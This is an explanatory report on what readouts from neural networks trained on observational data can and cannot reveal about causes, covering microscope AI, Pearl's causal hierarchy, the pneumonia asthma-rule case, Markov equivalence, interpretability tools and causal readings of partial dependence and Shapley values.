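# Correlation and causation in knowledge read from trained models

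## What is the difference between knowing a correlation and knowing a cause?

Two things correlate when knowing about one improves a guess about the other. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. A neural network trained on passively recorded data, such as hospital files, web text, or measurements of living cells, adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts those records well, and correlations are enough for that. Researchers can then obtain claims from the network, which this report calls readouts, by inspecting its internals or querying it with altered inputs. In fields such as medicine and biology, people want to act on what a model has learned, so it matters most there what a readout can reveal about causes when nobody intervened in the world to produce the data.

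### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is a proposal for advanced AI that relies entirely on readouts. It comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the proposal, though Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. Olah suggested using machine learning as a microscope. People would train a predictive model on a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use the findings to inform their own decisions. The model itself would never act. Safety researchers had mostly assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah liked to explain the idea by contrast with Google Translate. The ordinary tool is useful for its translations, whereas the microscope version would be an interface to all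 the linguistic knowledge that the translator holds implicitly.

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described the proposal in two steps. Developers first train a predictive model while using transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for actions that serve a goal. After training, they apply these tools again to find out what the model has picked up from its data, and people base their decisions on the findings. Hubinger thought the approach might suit work that consists of a few important decisions, such as running a company or directing research, but would help little with fine motor control or with decisions too numerous for a person to make. He reported that Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not compete with agents.

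Hubinger weighs the proposal on safety and competitiveness, and largely assumes that knowledge extracted from a good predictor can be used to make decisions. This isn't obvious, because choosing between actions requires knowing what would happen under each. Suppose a readout shows that patients on a certain drug live longer. A doctor can use this to guess which patients will live longer, but to prescribe the drug on that basis, the doctor also needs to know that the drug is the reason.

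### Observing and intervening

A drug that helps can still be correlated with worse outcomes. In an invented example, 100 people have mild headaches and 100 have severe ones, and 20 of the mild group and 80 of the severe group take aspirin. Aspirin cuts the share of headaches that last more than two hours from 20% to 10% in the mild group and from 60% to 40% in the severe group. Among the 100 people who took aspirin, 2 mild and 32 severe headaches last that long, or 34%. Among the 100 who did not, 16 mild and 12 severe ones do, or 28%. Long headaches are more common among aspirin takers, although the drug works, because most of them had severe headaches to begin with.

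The share of lasting headaches would be 25% if somebody gave aspirin to all 200, and 40% if they withheld it from everyone.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X has the value x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside, regardless of its usual causes. With X as taking aspirin and Y as a lasting headache, P(Y | X) is 34% and P(Y | do(X)) is 25%. A network trained on the records, however large, would converge on 34%, which is the correct figure for the records.

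A causal graph represents such a situation with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here severity has arrows to aspirin and to duration, and aspirin has an arrow to duration. Intervening on a variable removes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate. Severity confounds aspirin and duration. Timing helps identify possible confounders. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out in its own aspirin example that anything measured before the decision to treat is a potential confounder, while anything measured afterwards cannot have influenced that decision.

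A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. A drug for high blood pressure reduces the risk of a stroke by lowering the pressure, so blood pressure mediates the drug's benefit. Mediators need separate handling when a model predicts risk with and without a treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes feeding the model the pressure the patient would have had without the drug, for instance a reading of 140 taken before treatment began, even at later visits. Otherwise a model that already credits the drug with a benefit could count that benefit again through the lower reading.

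A collider is a common effect of two variables. Looking only at cases where the collider has a given value creates a correlation between its causes. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and the two faults may be uncorrelated across all cars. But among cars that will not start, a flat battery is more likely if the tank is full.

Pearl also sorted causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together, such as how long headaches last among people who take aspirin. Intervention concerns what an action would bring about, such as how long headaches would last if everyone took aspirin. The third level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a past case under different conditions, such as whether a headache that went away an hour after someone took aspirin would have gone away without it. Knowing the answers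 at one level is not, in general, enough to answer questions at the next, and systems with different causes can produce identical observational data.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case in which a model's internals could have led to a wrong decision dates from the 1990s. Researchers on a project based at the University of Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on these records, including neural networks and logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for risk), and found that their error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

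Another of the methods was a program that learned if-then rules. On one of the project's datasets, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports this result and explains that hospitals usually admitted such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana's lecture slides *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

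The researchers decided not to use their neural networks clinically. No one had found the asthma rule in a network; the researchers inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had too. They could have fixed that fault, but they worried about others they could not see, such as a similar pattern for pregnant women. Instead, they used logistic regression, whose asthma weight anyone could find and change.

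Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the same 14,199 patients. It computes risk as a sum of terms, one for each feature and a few for pairs of features, and a reader can plot each term. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than logistic regression, scoring 0.857 against 0.843 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The asthma term was again negative, so having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

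The plot showed exactly how the model used asthma, and the model matched the records. The mistake was using the model to decide where to treat patients. The hospital can choose where to treat a patient but not whether the patient has asthma, so it needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The model estimated P(death | asthma) under the hospitals' existing practice. Testing it on patients held out of the training data could not expose the problem, because those patients were treated at the same hospitals under the same practice.

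Some invented risks of death make the gap concrete:

| | Ordinary ward | Intensive care | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| With asthma | 18% | 8% | 30% |

Asthma raises the risk of death at every level of care. But if hospitals send patients with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to the ward, the records show that 8% of patients with asthma die, compared with 11% of the others, and asthma appears to save lives. If everyone went to the ward, asthma would add 7 percentage points of risk, and if everyone were sent home, it would add 17. The biology is the same in each case, so asthma has no single effect on death unless the treatment policy is specified. If the two groups differed in no other way, the 3-point advantage would be a causal effect of having asthma under the hospitals' original policy, but it would still be the wrong basis for deciding whom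 to send home.

Care is therefore a mediator here. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the treatment policy a confounding factor, but a confounder of asthma and death would have to cause asthma, and patients enter intensive care long after they are diagnosed with it. (Asthma does confound the relation between *care* and death, since it influences both.) The distinction matters because analysts usually adjust for a confounder by comparing patients who have the same value of it. Comparing patients on the same ward would give 18% against 11%, which is correct for the ward but leaves the risk at home unknown.

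*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the quantity the project wanted as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. Writers on medical prediction often call this kind of quantity counterfactual, but it belongs to Pearl's second level because it concerns what a policy would do to patients in general. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) writes this kind of quantity as the expected value of Yᵃ, the outcome under a hypothetical intervention that sets the treatment to a.

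The project could not calculate from its records how patients would fare at home, because the records contained no patients treated there. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who built the rule learner's models, stated in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that they assumed inpatients with a very low death rate would fare no worse as outpatients. That assumption fails badly for patients with asthma, and no amount of extra inpatient data would have shown this. Cooper and colleagues wanted any such predictions validated before use, preferably in randomised trials. For asthma, such a trial would mean randomly sending some high-risk patients home, and Caruana, in his slides, rules out collecting that data as unethical.

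The repairs Caruana and colleagues offer reflect this gap. A doctor can delete the asthma term from the additive model, or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would make a patient with asthma look about average, with a risk of roughly 11% in the invented numbers, when the risk at home is 30%. Redrawing it does better, but the doctor has to supply the size of the correction.

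Doctors also needed medical knowledge to notice the problem. They knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd. In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Medical knowledge did not explain other details. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The earlier jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and either might come from some unmeasured variable or from the model fitting noise. The plots could not show which explanation was right. This is a difficulty for microscope AI, which is meant to uncover things that nobody yet knows, because no expert would know enough to find a wrong answer absurd.

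*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a similar misreading during the Covid-19 pandemic. A British model of the risk of dying from Covid-19 made smoking look protective. The model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and holding a mediator fixed in this way hides the harm that smoking does through it. Respiratory disease can also be a collider. If an unmeasured genetic factor also causes it and affects survival, comparing people with the same disease status links smoking to that factor and creates a spurious association between smoking and death. The model's developers had warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers made one anyway, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding measures for people at high risk. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) write in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that neither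 the parameters nor the predictions of an ordinary prediction model have a causal interpretation, which is acceptable for many purposes but often falls short when the model supports decisions.

### Ways of reading a network

The asthma term was easy to find because the model was designed to keep each feature's contribution separate. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, distinguishes interpretable models like this one from explainability techniques, which help people understand an opaque model. Researchers need other tools for large neural networks, five of which recur in work on language, cells and proteins.

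- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input) to test whether those numbers suffice to predict some property, such as the tissue a cell came from.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a concept a person can name.
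- Attention weights are the numbers by which a transformer, the design behind most language models, sets how much each position in its input draws on the others.
- Attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral starting input to the real one.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another and records how the output changes. It is an intervention in the full sense of the word, carried out on the network and not on the patients or cells that the data describe.

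## Can the same data come from worlds with different causes?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and the other reading tools all start from a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. How much the weights can hold about causes depends on whether different causal systems would produce different data. Often they would not, as an example with two variables can show.

### Three worlds with one table

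Suppose researchers record whether each of two genes, X and Y, is active in a large number of cells, writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Each gene is active in half of the cells. Y is active in 80% of the cells where X is active and in 20% of the cells where X is inactive. Together these figures fix the share of cells of each kind:

| | Y=1 | Y=0 |
|---|---|---|
| X=1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X=0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

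Three invented causal systems, worlds A, B and C, all produce this table.

In world A, X causes Y. A fair coin flip sets X, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if X is 1 and 0.2 if X is 0. The share of cells with both genes active is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other three entries follow the same way.

In world B, neither gene affects the other. A hidden fair coin U, which might stand for whether the cell is about to divide, influences both. X equals U with probability 0.9, and Y equals U with probability 0.875. The genes agree when both match U or both differ from it, so they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. Since U is as likely to be 1 as 0, this splits evenly into 0.4 for both active and 0.4 for both inactive. The remaining 0.2 splits evenly between the two cases where only one gene is active.

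In world C, Y causes X. A fair coin decides Y, and X equals Y with probability 0.8, which gives the same table again.

A network that learns to predict Y from X would converge on 0.8 and 0.2 in every world, and it would score equally well on new cells. The worlds come apart only when somebody intervenes. If a researcher forces X on in every cell of world A, Y responds to X as before and is active in 80% of them. In world B, forcing X on breaks the link from U to X, but Y still follows U and stays at 50%. In world C, Y never depended on X, so it also stays at 50%. Forcing Y on instead separates B from C:

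| | World A (X causes Y) | World B (U causes both) | World C (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Y=1 among cells where X happens to be 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share with Y=1 after setting X to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share with X=1 after setting Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A drug that activates X would therefore raise Y in world A but not in the others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) uses the same three structures to explain why a cleverer analysis would not help. Any method that uses only the observed probabilities receives the same input in every world, so it must return the same answer in each, even though the correct answers differ.

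*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) uses this idea to define identifiability. Given a set of candidate systems, grouped by the observational data they would produce, a causal quantity is identifiable if it has a single value within each group. With A, B and C as the candidates, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is not identifiable. But if biologists knew that X only ever becomes active after Y's level is settled, they could rule out world A, and the answer would be 0.5 even though nobody could say whether B or C was the real one. So we can know what an action would do without knowing the whole causal structure.

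### Markov equivalence

Larger sets of variables offer more clues, mainly independences. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't improve a guess about the other. In a chain X → Z → Y, X and Y correlate, but they are independent among cases with the same value of Z, because X influences Y only through Z. The reversed chain Y → Z → X and the common cause X ← Z → Y imply exactly the same independence. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are instead independent across all cases, like the flat battery and the empty tank.

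Causal graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl's *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) gives a simple test for this. Two graphs without feedback loops are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose causes aren't linked to each other. Worlds A and C pass because each links X and Y with a single arrow, which can't contain a collider. World B also implies no independence between X and Y if U is unrecorded.

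Measuring the middle variable in a causal chain does not show which way the chain runs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares a chain from X through Z to Y with its reverse. In both, each variable matches its cause except for occasional errors, with error rates chosen so that the two chains produce identical data. With an error rate of 10% at each step, the paper's formulas give P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) as 0.82 if the chain runs from X to Y and 0.5 if it runs the other way.

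The number of graphs in an equivalence class measures how much the independences leave undetermined. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, note that small graphs have on average fewer than three companions in their class. The worst case is a graph that links every pair of variables, because it implies no independences and so allows every ordering of the variables. With ten variables, that class contains more than 3.6 million graphs. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) still proves that the average class stays small however many variables there are, if every graph is equally likely.

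That average is only weakly reassuring, because nearly all possible graphs are dense with arrows, while Jahn and colleagues expect useful real-world causal structures to be sparse. An arrow can be reversed without changing the independences if the two variables it joins have the same other direct causes. A sparse graph contains many such arrows that share no variables, and reversing one leaves the rest reversible, so thirty of them give more than a billion equivalent graphs. Jahn and colleagues proved that when variables have a constant number of links on average, the expected number of equivalent graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. If hidden common causes are possible, it grows at least exponentially in the square of the number of variables, and equivalent graphs can differ in which variables are directly linked.

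### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Features of a dataset other than independences, such as patterns in the noise, can sometimes determine an arrow's direction under further assumptions. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved a more general result about what can be determined from all the observational data together. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which has a function for each recorded variable that computes it from its direct causes and unrecorded background influences. Worlds A, B and C are all models of this kind, and a complete model is enough to answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels.

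The four authors say that intervention *collapses* to association for a given system if every model that matches the system's observational data also matches it on every intervention. Correlations would then be enough to answer any question about the effects of actions. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one.

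"Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. A collapse is still possible, for example when X is a fair coin and Y always copies it. Observations and interventions together then determine every counterfactual.

Observational data alone never fully determine the effects of interventions. The idea of the proof is to match any system in which one recorded variable affects another with a rival in which a single hidden variable sets all the recorded ones. Each value of the hidden variable produces one complete record and occurs as often as that record does in the data. For world A, the hidden variable would have four values, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The rival reproduces the table exactly, but setting X no longer affects Y. World B works similarly, with a coin flip as the hidden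 variable and some added noise.

A lack of correlation does not show that there is no effect, because a system with an effect can produce the same data as one in which nothing affects anything. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients receive a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. The treatment may do nothing. But perhaps a quarter of all patients never receive the treatment and would recover only with it, while it makes no difference to the rest. The records would be the same in both cases, but in the second, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

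Even an experiment can leave counterfactual questions open. A treatment might have no effect, with half of the patients recovering and half dying whether or not they receive it, or it might save one half and kill the other. A randomised trial would find 50% recovery in both groups either way. But a treated patient who died would have died without the treatment in the first case and recovered in the second. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses topology to reach a similar conclusion about the hierarchy, finding that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in the topological sense.

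Bareinboim and colleagues caution that the theorem does not prove causal inference impossible. It considers every conceivable alternative to the true system, and outside knowledge, such as a partly known causal graph, can rule out enough of them to leave a single answer. Observational data alone can also narrow down the effects of actions. In the running example, the table limits P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) to between 0.4 and 0.9, because the cells with X=1 already record what Y does in that case.

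### The limit applies to neural networks

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically whether such a network would therefore find the true mechanism given enough data. The paper defines a neural causal model, in which a separate network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Unlike an ordinary predictor, this model determines the outcome of every intervention, since a user can replace any of the networks with a constant.

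Xia and colleagues proved that for any structural causal model there is a neural one that matches it at all three levels. They also showed that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem still holds for these neural models. One neural model can match world A and another can match world B, and both fit the table perfectly. Training on the table gives no reason to prefer either, so a neural model that can represent the true causes won't necessarily learn them.

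To address this, they build in a causal graph by hand, restricting which variables each network receives as input and which variables share noise. Given the graph, their algorithm checks whether the data determine a particular effect and, if so, estimates it.

### The consequence for readouts

A network's weights depend on the data, the architecture, the training procedure and chance. Any given set of records is as likely in world A as in world B or C. If developers use the same architecture and training procedure in all three worlds, any given set of weights is also equally likely in each, and so is any result a researcher gets by inspecting those weights.

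Suppose worlds A and B produce the same data, but X drives Y only in world A. If a probe indicates that X drives Y in 70% of training runs in world A, it will also do so in 70% of runs in world B. If the two worlds are equally probable beforehand, and the probe indicates no influence in the other runs, it is right half the time. Better interpretability would make the description of the network more accurate, but the probe would still be right half the time.

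Any further information about causes has to come from built-in assumptions, unless the records include the results of interventions, as text about experiments does. For example, an architecture might allow earlier measurements to influence later ones but not the reverse, or a training procedure might favour simple mechanisms. These assumptions may well be right, but they don't come from the data, and they are easy to overlook once a result looks like something the network learned from the data.

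Causal foundation models illustrate how estimates depend on assumptions. Developers train these networks on many datasets, typically simulated, drawn from a chosen range of causal systems. Given a new dataset, the network estimates the effect of a treatment without further training. If the chosen range includes only systems in which X is the treatment and no unrecorded factor influences both X and Y, the ideal answer for the table above is 0.8. The network would give that answer in world B as well. Stith and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of hidden confounding cannot be tested in practice.

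*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows a gap of this kind in ordinary image classifiers. The researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' predictions differed from labels based on shape for 26% of the edits. Labels based on colour differed from the shape labels equally often, which suggests that the networks were classifying by colour.

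The same paper proves a lower bound on the error under interventions for any learner that sees only observational data. If two candidate systems fit the data perfectly but give different answers to 40% of the possible interventions, then the learner's expected error is at least 20% for at least one of them. More data of the same kind does not lower the bound if it never includes the cases that would distinguish the candidates.

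### How much is missing

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures how much information the answers about interventions contain beyond the observational data. This gap is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the answers when given the data.

His main example can be written out with 21 variables. One is a fair coin. Ten others, the A-variables, copy the coin. The last ten, the B-variables, each have some of the A-variables as direct causes, and a B-variable is 1 only if the coin and all of those causes are 1. Without interventions, all 21 variables are always equal, and each of the two possible records turns up half the time. A very short program can describe these data, but there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible arrows from A-variables to B-variables, and we can't determine from the data which ones exist. Since each arrow can be present or absent, about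 10³⁰ different systems produce the same data.

Interventions would reveal the arrows. Setting an A-variable to 0 makes the B-variables it causes always 0, while the rest are still 1 half the time. Specifying the effects of all such interventions takes about 100 bits for a typical system in the family. The number of bits is generally about a quarter of the square of the number of variables, and it stays that large even if the effects only need to be roughly right. If every system in the family is equally likely beforehand, a learner with unlimited observational data has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting all the effects right. Ten experiments, one on each A-variable, would be enough if each ran long enough to reveal the exact probabilities.

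Emadi built this family to make the gap as large as possible, and real variables rarely agree perfectly. He also shows that knowing the causal graph shrinks the gap to a constant if every combination of values sometimes occurs and the background influences are independent. If the graph is unknown but every independence in the data is assumed to reflect its structure, the gap can still be as large as the information needed to put the variables in order, which is about 65 bits for 21 variables. In another family that Emadi constructs, hidden common causes leave a gap that grows in proportion to the number of variables, even when the graph is known.

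## What do a model's internals show about causes in the world?

Researchers often can't experiment on patients or cells, but they can experiment freely on a network trained on records of them. They can change an input, delete a unit or overwrite an activation, and then observe the output. This lets them answer causal questions about the network, but whether it also lets them answer any about the patients or cells depends on how the network's computation relates to the real mechanism.

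Suppose a network predicts Y from X alone in world B, where a hidden coin U drives both genes. Changing its input from X=0 to X=1 raises the predicted chance that Y is active from 0.2 to 0.8. The input caused that rise, because the researcher changed nothing else. Yet forcing gene X on in the cells leaves Y active in 50% of them. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. A machine's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so once the other inputs are accounted for, no hidden common cause can link an input to the output. A causal claim about the world needs an argument that no such common cause exists.

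Even a model's own behavior is harder to explain in terms of anything larger than a single input. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that hidden confounding can return when researchers ask about features of a whole image instead of its pixels. For example, an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray might often appear with a hospital's label in the corner, and the classifier might be responding to the label.

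### What each reading tool can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's three levels to claims about the insides of language models. Besides the tools described earlier, they consider ablation, which disables a component, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. They set the claims that researchers make against the evidence that each tool provides:

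| Tool | What a positive result establishes | A claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations suffice to predict a property | The network uses that property in its computation |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few dictionary entries at a time can rebuild the activations | These entries are the network's concepts, and no other dictionary would do as well |
| Attribution | The output is sensitive to an input in a particular case | The input plays the same role in other cases |
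| Patching or ablation | Changing a component changes the output on the tested inputs | The component is necessary, or is the only one that produces the behaviour |
| Steering | A direction can push behaviour one way | The direction stands for a single concept that the network computes with |

Joshi and colleagues use the running example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. A probe may predict refusals accurately from the activations of one layer, but an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Changing the activations directly would rule out this confounding. But if patching one component causes a refusal, that shows only that the component is sufficient on those prompts, and other components may be equally sufficient. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends two tests, one that restores a behaviour by patching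 and one that destroys it.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to check because someone has to interpret each dictionary entry. Researchers often have a language model describe an entry, then test how well the description predicts when the entry is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues report that descriptions can score well on this test even for random structure, so a good score is weak evidence that the model learned a concept in training.

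Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and they concede that some of these verbs may be conventions of the field.

All the claims in the table are about the network. In world B, a researcher could correctly show that the input for X is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction, and correctly trace the only path from it to the output, even though gene X has no effect on gene Y. Applying these findings to the cells requires the further premise that the network computes Y the way the cells do.

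### When a readout equals a causal effect

For one kind of readout, the missing premise can be stated exactly. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot in 2001 as a way to display what a complicated model has learned about one input. To get its value at X=x, an analyst sets X to x in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. If C stands for the other inputs and f for the model, the result is

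PD(x) = Σ f(x, c) P(C=c),

where the sum runs over every value c that C takes. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the same as a formula Pearl published in 1993, the back-door adjustment:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=x, C=c) P(C=c).

The two are equal if f has learned the true probability of Y given X and C, and if C meets Pearl's conditions. The formula compares cases that share the same c, then weights each c by how common it is among all cases, whereas ordinary conditioning weights it by how common it is among cases where X = x. In the aspirin example, adjustment gives equal weight to the mild group's 10% risk and the severe group's 40% risk, which yields the 25% risk that would result if everyone were treated.

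Suppose a model in world B takes both X and U as inputs and has learned the probabilities perfectly. It predicts 0.875 when U is 1 and 0.125 when U is 0, whatever X is. Its partial dependence is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5 at both X=1 and X=0, which matches the outcome's probability when somebody sets the gene. A model that takes only X has no other input to average over, so its partial dependence is 0.8 at X=1 and 0.2 at X=0.

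Pearl's back-door criterion sets two conditions on C in the causal graph. No variable in C may be a direct or indirect effect of X. C must also block every back-door path, which is any path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Including the middle variable of a chain or a common cause in C blocks a path, while including a collider opens a path that was blocked.

Adding inputs can therefore do harm. Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which a variable, here called Z, is a common cause of X and Y, so C must include it. Z is also a collider on a second path, X ← V → Z ← W → Y. Including Z alone closes the first path but opens the second, so the analyst must also include V or W to close both.

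In world C no choice of inputs helps, because the arrow from Y to X is itself the back-door path. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with a regression that uses a student's grade to estimate how many hours the student worked. The estimate may be useful to a teacher, but adding a few points to the grade does not change how long the student worked.

Pearl's formula also needs overlap, which means every combination of x and c occurs in the data. Suppose X in world B copied U without error. The records would then contain only cells with X=U=1, where Y is active 87.5% of the time, and cells with X=U=0, where it is active 12.5% of the time. A model that relied only on U would fit them perfectly, and its partial dependence on X would be 0.5 at both values of X. A model that relied only on X would fit equally well, but its partial dependence would be 0.875 at X=1 and 0.125 at X=0. The architecture and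 training procedure determine what each model predicts for the combinations that never occur.

Zhao and Hastie used the method to study how air pollution affects house prices, training three kinds of model on data from 506 areas around Boston. In the plots, pollution appeared to have little effect until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 in the dataset's units, where prices dropped. For this to be causal, pollution must not affect any of the other inputs. Zhao and Hastie considered this assumption reasonable, though they said their structural assumptions rested on their own subjective judgement. It is open to doubt, because the inputs included the share of lower-class residents, and dirty air might drive richer people away. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or due to leftover confounding.

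When X affects other inputs, a partial dependence plot leaves out the effect X has through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that the plot shows the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing X while the other variables keep the values they already had. In Zhao and Hastie's data on 398 car models, Japanese cars went much further on a gallon than American ones, but American engines were more than twice as large on average. With engine size and the other inputs held fixed, the advantage of Japanese cars was small. The large difference matters to a buyer choosing between cars, while the small one matters to someone comparing the manufacturers' technology.

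Zhao and Hastie conclude that partial dependence can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. They note that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect the back-door condition.

### Shapley values and the missing inputs

Partial dependence averages over many cases. To explain a single prediction, analysts often use Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

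This requires deciding what the model outputs when only some inputs are known. The *observational* approach fills in the unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. The *interventional* approach draws the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, ignoring the known ones, as partial dependence does.

The interventional and observational approaches can divide credit for the same prediction differently. In world B, the model with both inputs predicts 0.875 for a cell with X=1 and U=1, which is 0.375 above the average of 0.5. Under the interventional approach, revealing X never changes the expected output, so U receives all 0.375. Under the observational approach, revealing X first raises the expected output to 0.8, because X=1 makes U=1 likely, while revealing X second adds nothing. X therefore receives the average of 0.3 and 0, or 0.15, and U receives 0.225. The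 observational approach thus gives 40% of the credit to X, which affects neither the model's output nor Y in the cells.

Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue that the interventional approach is conceptually right. They think that presenting interventional values as a mere approximation to observational ones, as the popular software package SHAP did, encouraged flawed "improvements" to the package. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the opposing view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management. They object that the interventional approach feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur in reality, which can inflate the credit given to strongly correlated features. This is the overlap problem again, since a model's behaviour on a body weight of 40 kilograms and a waist of 150 centimetres may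 reveal little about people.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan records to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. An applicant who wants to change the model's decision needs to know which inputs the model uses, so the interventional ranking is more useful to them. The experiment does not show that changing those features would make anyone more likely to repay.

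For scientific discovery, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" favoured the observational approach, which it described as true to the data. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because the observational values gave some credit to true causes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional values did about as well when the underlying model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Training the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the observational values took six hours.

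A ranking like this can help a laboratory decide what to test first. But the simulation was designed so that every cause was among the inputs and no hidden factor affected both the genes and the response. In real tumours, spreading credit over a correlated group would also credit genes that correlate with the response only because of an unrecorded common cause, as X does in world B.

The interventional approach can also fail to credit a real cause. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, a good model may use only Z, so X gets no credit even though changing X would change Y. Bucur (2025) works through a linear case in which a prediction uses only one of two correlated variables. Depending on the causal graph, the unused variable may deserve none, half or all of the credit for what the two share. It makes sense to give it all of that credit if it drives the other variable, and none if it is only a by-product.

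### Why internal features need not be real variables

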